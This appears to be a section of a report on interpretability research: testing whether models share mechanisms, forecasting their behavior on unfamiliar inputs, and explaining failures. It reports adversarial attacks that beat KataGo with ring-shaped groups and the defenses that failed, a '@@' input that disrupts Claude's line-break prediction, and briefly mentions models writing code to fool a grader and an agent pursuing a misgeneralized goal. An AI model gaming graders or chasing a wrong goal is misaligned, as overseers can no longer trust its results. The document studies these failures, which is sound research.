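In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models work alike without explaining how either works. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task, so each variant should still use the original's method. Then they check whether a variant's internal states are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same method, a variant should be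 closer to its own original only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

They first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, converted them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of transformers built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs built from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01, so the score seems to reflect how similar two programs are.

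They then used the task of supplying the recipient's name to compare GPT-2 models with Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. The score averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to share a method, in line with earlier findings, so researchers could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

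The method has some of the weaknesses described above. To make the variants, researchers must first find a circuit to decide which components don't matter, and that circuit may not be unique. The comparison also assumes that similar methods produce internal states related by a linear mapping. And a high score doesn't show what the shared method is, since two models could share the same set of heuristics. Researchers could identify it by comparing a trained model with transformers built to run known methods, such as the school method for addition and a particular set of heuristics. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting programs suggest that the score could distinguish such methods, at least in small networks.

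## Forecasting behavior on unseen inputs from the inside

Rival explanations of a network can fit every input that researchers have tried and still predict different outputs for the next one. A harder test of an explanation is to use it to predict the network's answers on inputs that weren't used to form it, and then run the network on them. Biderman and colleagues treat such predictions as the main way to judge whether any scientific theory is accurate. In one of their examples, Charles Darwin came across an orchid in 1862 with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimeters long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar, and more than four decades later someone found it.

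Testing a component on familiar inputs often can't show what it does. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and no training sentence would show which. The two interpretations predict different translations for a sentence that mentions a female doctor.

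### A string on which two rules disagree

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied shuffles) created this kind of ambiguity deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses True or False, using only strings on which two rules agree. Under the counting rule, a string is True if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

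The rules disagree on `())(`. The counting rule gives True because the string has two parentheses of each kind. The nesting rule uses the depth, a running total that goes up by 1 for each opening parenthesis and down by 1 for each closing one. Here the depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0. The −1 means that a closing parenthesis has no earlier opening parenthesis to match, so the nesting rule gives False. The table also includes a cruder rule that some of the networks used, which is to answer True whenever the first symbol is an opening parenthesis.

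| String | Depth | Counting | Nesting | First symbol | Could occur in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | True | Yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | True | Yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | True | No |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | False | No |

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data and strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. Each network then classified 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

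Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90 percent of the strings, though only three of them rejected every one. Eighteen networks were classifying strings by their first symbol and rejected about 55 percent, the share that begin with a closing parenthesis. The other 158 fell in between. Some were close to one of the rules, but results varied widely, especially among three-layer networks.

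### What attention on ordinary strings predicts

Li and colleagues wanted to predict these differences without using any test strings. They looked at how each head divided its attention among the symbols at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. In some heads, all the symbols at negative depth got more attention than all the others, or all of them got less. If a head did this on at least 80 percent of the ordinary strings that had both kinds of symbol, the researchers called it hierarchical. (Ordinary strings can dip below zero as long as their counts are unequal.)

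Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the test strings. However, 32 percent of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head. That isn't surprising, because a transformer can also check nested brackets with evenly spread attention. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

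A simpler predictor uses only a network's training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The researchers compared predictors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Settings shared with networks already tested | New combination of depth and weight decay |
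|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ordinary strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When many networks with the same settings had already been tested, the settings predicted a new network's behavior better than its heads did. The settings were nearly useless for predicting behavior under a new combination, where the heads still helped. Even among networks with the same settings, wherever results were mixed, those with hierarchical heads tended to reject more test strings than those without.

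### The same test with English questions

The second population was 79 transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network should move the main clause's auxiliary verb to produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so both rules gave the same question. All 79 networks were perfect on ordinary sentences, and they differed almost only in their random seeds, so their settings gave no way to predict which rule a network would follow.

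This time the researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 20 percent of their attention in at least 80 percent of ordinary sentences. They found such a head in 59 networks. Their figures imply that 45 of those (76 percent) favored the main auxiliary in the new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 networks without one (40 percent).

The reasoning behind this prediction is weaker than for parentheses. In ordinary sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The link to the right rule is a correlation, and the researchers could establish it only because they had 79 networks to compare. For parentheses they also had a reason to expect the link, because a network that only counts doesn't need to compute where the depth falls below zero.

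### A heuristic that ordinary data can't reveal

Of the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay, 18 followed the first symbol, and no other networks did. On ordinary strings, the first-symbol rule alone would score about 75 percent, because it is right about every True string but wrong about half of the False ones. The 18 networks scored above 99 percent on those strings, so they can't have relied on that rule alone.

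Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on others. Two findings support this. Weight decay tends to remove circuits that are no longer useful, and no network trained with it ended up following the first symbol. Snapshots taken during training also indicate that many one-layer networks go through a phase of classifying the test strings by their first symbol. But they didn't locate the circuit, so this remains a hypothesis.

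The heuristic may always be active, with nothing suppressing it, but be redundant on ordinary strings. Suppose a network answers True only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. Every ordinary string with equal counts is properly nested and therefore begins with an opening parenthesis, so the second condition never changes the answer on these strings. In the test strings the counts are always equal, so the answer depends only on the first symbol. If the heuristic is redundant in this way, weight decay would tend to remove it.

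On either account, no amount of testing on ordinary strings would expose the heuristic. Ablation on those strings wouldn't either, because switching the heuristic off would not reduce accuracy. A circuit could be perfectly faithful on ordinary data and still omit the part of the network that controls the answers on other inputs. To find such a heuristic, a tester can look for conditions that always occur together in the training data, such as equal counts and an opening parenthesis at the start, and build inputs where only one of them holds.

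### Heads that work against the rule they predict

The hierarchical heads were of two main types. A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the symbols at negative depth, which break the nesting rule. A sign-matching head does this only if the whole string ends at negative depth, and otherwise favors the other symbols. Every test string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from the evidence that the string is badly nested. Yet among the networks with hierarchical heads on ordinary strings, 81 percent had sign-matching heads but no violation-detecting heads.

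To see what the heads contribute, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer test strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Changing one head at a time produced the same pattern, with smaller effects. So although a sign-matching head is good evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, it makes the network follow that rule less well.

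The researchers suspect that these heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, it makes sense that the heads predict the rule, because a head can sort symbols by depth only if something earlier in the network has worked out the depth. Consistent with this, no hierarchical head appeared in a first layer. The attention pattern therefore shows that the network has worked out the depth, even when the head uses it badly. In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

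Equalizing the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average but greatly changed accuracy on the test strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think the networks may have backup circuits that compensate on ordinary strings but become unreliable on others. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings became violation-detecting on the test strings. Switching off a component without harm on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on other inputs.

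### Predicting which answers are wrong in a single model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each answer from a model, mainly Llama 3 8B Instruct, was right. They used five tasks for which earlier research had at least partly identified a mechanism. In one, a sentence mentions two people, one of them twice, and the model must give the name that occurs only once. As an intermediate step, it computes whether that name comes first or second.

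Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model's internal state holds this intermediate result. If the right name comes second in a new prompt, the researchers copy the part of the internal state that should hold "second" into the model's runs on several older prompts that it answered correctly. The model should now give the second name in those prompts too. The more reliably it does so, the higher the estimated chance that its answer to the new prompt is right.

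The researchers compared this with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. In this table, AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe on last word of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
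|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name occurs once? Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? Prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions. Extra misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings but had no consistent advantage on unchanged prompts. The probe beat it on price ranges (0.96 vs. 0.91), and confidence beat it on exam questions (0.81 vs. 0.79), where the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond how the model picks an option.

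In one comparison, counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the change. The prompt contained two examples of cities from a single country, followed by a question about which country a city is in. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped from 90 to 72 percent. Confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

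Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did on changed ones, and those few tended to be features the model used to produce its answers. This seems to conflict with the sign-matching heads, which predicted a rule they hindered, but the studies had different evidence. Researchers can check whether a by-product usually accompanies a rule when they have hundreds of networks, but not when they have only one model. In that case, a feature's causal role gives them another reason to expect it to remain informative.

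However, a causal role isn't enough to make a state useful for predicting correctness, since some states in early layers poorly predicted whether the answer was right even though they strongly affected it. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these states easily, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

Counterfactual simulation also needs the new prompt and the model's internal state on it, so it is more like a monitor during use than a forecast made in advance. Each check requires running the model several more times, and the researchers skipped it for a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

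*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behavior in a smaller circuit, which may make it possible to base such alarms on less of the network. The margin by which this circuit scores its answer above the alternatives helps predict the original model's errors, with a median AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for an equally small circuit found without the extra training. Discarding the 30 percent of answers with the smallest margins raised accuracy from 78 to 91 percent. Much larger circuits found without the extra training often predicted errors even better, so the main benefit of the training is that the circuit can be smaller.

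### A visual illusion for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can sometimes use a mechanism to find a specific input that should cause a mistake. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the last line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude should start a new line.

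Claude counts the characters in the current line and estimates the line width. Attention heads compare the two to estimate how much room is left, and the model combines this with the length of the word it is about to write. When the researchers edited the part of the internal state that holds the character count, Claude changed its prediction about the line break.

Some of the heads involved normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in other kinds of text, these heads sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. Programmers' tools use "@@" in lists of changes to a file, where it can make sense to start counting from that point. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the insertion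 disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break.

To check whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, they tried 180 pairs. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of those were also related to code. In general, the more the counting heads attended to a pair, the more it disrupted the prediction.

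This is a success for inspection, because few testers would have thought of putting "@@" in a sentence about metals. But the researchers didn't derive this example from the counting mechanism alone. They also had to see what the same heads did on other text, and they found the other disruptive pairs by trying them. They predicted that the count would go wrong, but not how often this happens in real use. As with the first-symbol heuristic, a rule that does no harm on the text where it was learned affects the answer somewhere else.

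### Ranking models by how stable their circuits are

A developer choosing among several models might only need to know which one will perform best on new data. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this, based on whether a model uses the same circuit for the same thing in different settings. Their main test used images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained 48 image classifiers on three styles and tested them on the fourth.

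The researchers extract the circuit that a classifier uses to recognize each kind of object in each style. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same object in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different objects. If the similarity averages 0.8 for the same object and 0.3 for different objects, such as a dog and a horse, the score is 0.5.

The circuit score's rank correlation with accuracy on the unseen style was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.73 for plain accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles. On two larger sets of images, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the circuit score and 0.68 and 0.62 for plain accuracy. The practical gain was smaller than one might expect from these correlations. In one test, a developer would have had to try the top 5 models ranked by circuit score to be sure of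 including the best one, or the top 7 ranked by plain accuracy.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but only if models that generalize better always have higher scores. They don't prove that condition but support it with the correlations from their experiments, so the proof adds little independent evidence that the method works. The score also needs data from several distinct settings, and with only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A high score indicates that a model will probably do better than lower-scoring models, but not which inputs it will get wrong.

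### What carries over to large models

The method that worked for parentheses, finding an internal pattern that tends to accompany a rule across many networks, can't be used on leading language models because nobody trains hundreds of copies of one. Li and colleagues also expect single attention heads to play a less isolated role in larger models. Developers could instead study populations of small models, much as they already use small training runs to predict a large model's loss. They would then have to show that the same pattern accompanies the same rule in the large model, which the experiments on parentheses and questions didn't test.

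Direct evidence about language models is mixed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to find thousands of unexpected behaviors, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. The system edited the prompt, for example by renaming the parameters, and measured how often the behavior still occurred. A separate AI agent then predicted whether each edit would change the behavior.

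Some agents could only read the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and many variations of the experiment. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them. The agents had to guess that link, and they could often guess it just as well from the conversation alone.

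These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who started with a known task and tested for a specific intermediate result. Karvonen and colleagues gave their agents general descriptions of activations, with no established mechanism to check. They note that most of the behaviors were simple and that the tools might do better on sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. But they also find the lack of benefit on simple cases discouraging.

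Some methods now forecast a model's behavior without explaining its internals. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to forecast another model's behavior from a single written chain of reasoning. After training on two datasets, the forecasting model could adapt to a third with at most 600 further steps. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the models' own answers, and these predictions improved even on kinds of prompt absent from the training. Biderman and colleagues point out that successful prediction doesn't by itself amount to understanding. Still, anyone who relies on an internal explanation should show that it predicts better than these methods do.

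Forecasting with a simplified copy of a model adds the risk that the copy generalizes differently from the original. The copy can fail where the original succeeds. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports that such a copy sometimes also generalizes better than the original, and a forecast based on it would then make the original look safer than it is.

For a large model, the most useful forecasts are specific ones like the prediction about "@@". A researcher who thinks a model runs a particular algorithm can write down, before testing it, which unfamiliar inputs it should get right and which it should get wrong. Someone else can forecast the results on the same inputs using only the model's ordinary answers. If the researcher's forecasts are clearly better, especially where the two sets disagree, that is some reason to trust the explanation on inputs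 that nobody can test in advance.

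## How each kind of implementation fails outside the tested range

Knowing how similar networks have failed helps predict where a network will fail. Researchers have often seen networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they have less often examined the networks' internals to find out why, so many explanations of these failures are inferred from behavior.

### Inputs that few heuristics cover

A set of heuristics can fail because too few of them apply or, as in the sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong, because they support the right answer too weakly. The right answer then scores close to the alternatives, so a tester can catch some of these errors by checking answers that the model chose by a small margin. This check doesn't work when the heuristics that apply all favor a wrong answer.

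Networks that output a quantity, instead of choosing among answers, can become increasingly inaccurate as inputs move further outside the tested range. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of ten neurons that learns to square numbers between −1 and 4. The network can produce only straight segments joined at corners, so it only approximates the curve, and its largest error in that range was 0.27. Beyond the last corner, its output continues in a straight line, so the error grows with distance. A line tangent to the curve at 4, for example, reaches only 64 at 10, where the right answer is 100. The cause is certain in this case because it follows from the network's design.

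### A ring of stones in Go

The best-documented case of a very strong system failing on a rare structure comes from the game of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search looks ahead. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

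In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program only to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

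The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. A novice can beat this adversary, but it lures KataGo into forming a large group that loops around and connects to itself, then slowly surrounds the group and captures it. In one game, KataGo could have saved its group with a simple move at any time before move 189. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

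Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Two other superhuman programs share the fault. The adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either.

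### Three defenses that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. The networks soon learned to beat the original adversary, which won none of its 400 games against a version that used search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the retrained KataGo.

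Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. In the other, they used a vision transformer (a transformer that works on images or boards) in place of KataGo's usual type of network. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that use rings. Each adversary trained against the version listed, but the amount of compute varied, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

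| Version of the program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

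KataGo plays better than any human at far fewer than 4,096 visits, so all of these rates are alarming. But the defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary was trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train its target. It beat the version with nine rounds of retraining in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096.

In the nine-round experiment, each retrained version won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. The next adversary then won with a ring that differed in size, position, or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations subtle and equally easy to handle.

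Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally be able to capture one in return, but superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position, forbids the recapture. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it was less effective when KataGo searched more.

In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about this research, KataGo's creator, David Wu, reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The rule almost never affects the right move, and the same shape is usually harmless. A network that ignores the rule would therefore do almost as well in training.

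In August 2026, KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient. They don't mention rings in their announcements. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable to the same attack, so the new design alone is a poor reason to expect the fault to disappear.

### What goes wrong inside KataGo

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack. The attacked KataGo networks were convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points on the board. To judge a large group, such a network has to pass counts from stone to stone. At each stone, it might add that stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other.

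If the group is shaped like a line or a tree, every count eventually reaches an end, and the total is right. A ring has no end, so the count keeps going around and includes the same liberties again. After three trips around a ring with two liberties, the total is six, and the group looks safe.

To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it has already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so training rewarded the better method very little. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right.

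When Wu edited a position to break a ring but kept the other important features, the misjudgment went away. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which moving or recoloring one or two stones completed or broke a ring without changing which groups were safe. A few channels in layer 26 of the network, each of which holds one value for every point on the board, differed strongly between the paired positions. Training the network on rings changed the same channels. But the retrained network already differed from the old one in earlier layers, especially from around layer 21, so the researchers think the fault may begin before layer 26.

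The researchers have therefore found where the network reacts to a ring, but not a count that grows as it goes around. There is also a reason to doubt that the network simply miscounts liberties, because KataGo receives liberty counts, calculated by ordinary code, as part of its input. Wu's description on a Go forum, under the name lightvector, is broader and includes eyes as well as liberties. (An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group with two eyes is normally safe.)

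The transformer's losses are also evidence against convolution as the cause, since attention can connect distant points in a single step. But a transformer could learn to double count too, so its losses don't rule out that explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the training process, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never explore such positions.

If Wu is right, Go isn't a clear example of a heuristic ensemble. Passing counts along the stones is one short procedure that works for every group without a large ring, so by this report's definition it is a general algorithm on that domain. It fails on large rings for the same reason that a road map search fails when the programmer forgets to mark the places it has already visited.

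The later attacks suggest that the networks learned to handle rings case by case. The retrained networks handled familiar rings but lost to slightly different ones, whereas a network that had learned to keep track of the stones it had counted should handle any ring. Wu points out that fights involving rings vary in a great many ways, such as the size of the ring and whether the group inside it is alive. Training games cover ordinary fights well but include too few rings, and what the network learns from one kind of ring doesn't seem to transfer to others.

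Language models have trouble judging groups too. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether a language model can tell if a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty, which players call atari. Accuracy was lower for larger groups. One test used pairs of slightly different positions in which the same move gave atari in one but not the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6 percent of pairs and answered "atari" to both in 58.1 percent. This evidence is purely behavioral, but it suggests the model responds to how a threatened group typically looks.

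### Running out of layers

A general algorithm can fail because the network has too few layers to finish it. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous one, a transformer has to fit all the steps into a fixed number of layers or rearrange them.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) examines such rearrangements for finite automata. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed set of states, such as "even" and "odd" in the parity task. Processing 1,000 symbols this way takes 1,000 steps, but a transformer needs far fewer layers if it combines the steps in pairs, as the shuffle-tracking networks did. The paper proves that for many automata, a constant number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. In experiments, transformers trained in the ordinary way learned such shortcuts.

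Unlike a heuristic, a shortcut in this sense can be exact, but it can still be fragile. For parity, attention can count all the ones at once, and an MLP then determines whether the count is even. Suppose the training strings have 40 symbols, each equally likely to be a zero or a one. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has under 10 ones or over 30, so training includes almost no examples with those counts. The network might then fail on a string of the same length with 35 ones, and a tester who varied only the length would miss this failure.

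The number of layers therefore sets an upper limit on what a network can do, and trained networks often fall well short of it. The networks that tracked shuffled objects, for example, failed at lengths that their layers could in principle have handled.

A language model can get around the limit by writing out its steps, because each new token comes from another pass through all the layers.

### Why training can miss multiplication

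Sometimes a network has enough layers for an exact method but training doesn't find it, as with multiplying two four-digit numbers. In 1,234 × 5,678, the thousands digit of the answer depends on all eight digits of the input. Four pairs of digits contribute 1 × 8 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 5 = 60 to the thousands column, and the columns to the right carry in 6. The total is 66, so the thousands digit is 6.

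*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) compares small transformers trained on this task in different ways. Those trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1 percent of the products completely right. Another network, with only two layers, got every product right after training with implicit chain-of-thought, a method that includes written steps early in training and gradually removes them until the network gives the answer directly.

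The researchers found that attention heads in the successful network combine pairs of digits and store the results at earlier positions, where later heads retrieve them. The networks trained on answers alone hadn't learned these links between distant digits. To test this explanation, the researchers gave such a network one extra training target, the running total of each column (66 in the example), and its accuracy rose to 99 percent. This is unusually good evidence about a failure, because they found the fault by inspecting the mechanism and then repaired it.

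*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are far apart only because people write numbers in a line. In a grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a network that repeats such steps needs just 321 parameters. But language models read numbers as a line of tokens, so they still face the difficulty that Bai and colleagues describe.

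A network trained on the steps of an algorithm may not follow them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a network trained to imitate insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by moving one number at a time into place. They decoded the network's internal state after every step. By step 4, half of the 64 test lists were in order, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every one of them. The network had learned to sort in fewer steps and mostly did not follow the ones it was trained to copy.

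Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that had to round its internal state to one of a few fixed roles after each step. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted lists of 64 and 128 with 100 percent accuracy. It can repeat its basic step as often as a list requires, which a transformer can't do within a single pass. Without extra training signals about the algorithm's inner loop, however, the network failed even on lists of 16.

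### The right skill with the wrong aim

A network can also carry out a sound procedure for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dealt with the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

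"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same behavior throughout training, so both had earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting more than it needed.

The evidence here is mainly behavioral, and it doesn't show whether the agent had learned to head for the end of the level or only to move right. Testing the agent on a level that ends on the left would distinguish the two.

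The agent's navigation still worked, so proving that it navigates well would not have revealed this failure. The agent also would not have looked confused to an observer. Anyone who claims that a network runs a general algorithm therefore has to specify what the algorithm is for, and a tester has to check that separately.

### Puzzles that grow until models fail

In June 2025, a dispute began over what it means when a model solves small puzzles but fails on large ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, increasing the size of each step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size.

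As in long sums, a low, constant error rate per step could produce much of this collapse. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model uses the right procedure and gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently, it solves 88 percent of 7-disk puzzles (127 moves), 36 percent of 10-disk puzzles (1,023 moves) and 2 percent of 12-disk puzzles (4,095 moves). A steep fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the procedure.

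But Shojaee and colleagues also found that models began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Random slips wouldn't explain that difference, and the researchers suggested that the river puzzle was rarer in the model's training data.

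Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected mainly that models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was too long to write out, as their output stated, and that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers had no solution, so models failed them however well they reasoned. Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program for a 15-disk tower. This shows that they could write down the procedure, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves by themselves. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

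Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tested these objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still ran into trouble at around eight disks when they could solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller portions, so the original study was right that output limits weren't the only problem with the towers. It was wrong about the river puzzles, because models succeeded with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions.

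Everyone in this dispute observed only what the models wrote, and nobody traced the failures inside a network. The models also date from 2025, so the problem sizes at which they failed don't show what models can do in late 2026.

How people use a model can matter as much as the model itself. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, using a small model with no special training for reasoning. They gave the model the strategy in the prompt, had each call handle one move, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

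### Whether overlapping rules provide a margin of safety

The rules in a heuristic ensemble overlap, so if one fails, the others might outvote it and still produce the right answer. There is some evidence for this on familiar inputs, since Llama 3 8B still got most sums right when Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of heuristic.

Overlapping rules give more protection when they fail on different inputs. Suppose three rules are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time if the rules fail independently, but 10 percent of the time, the same as a single rule, if they always fail together.

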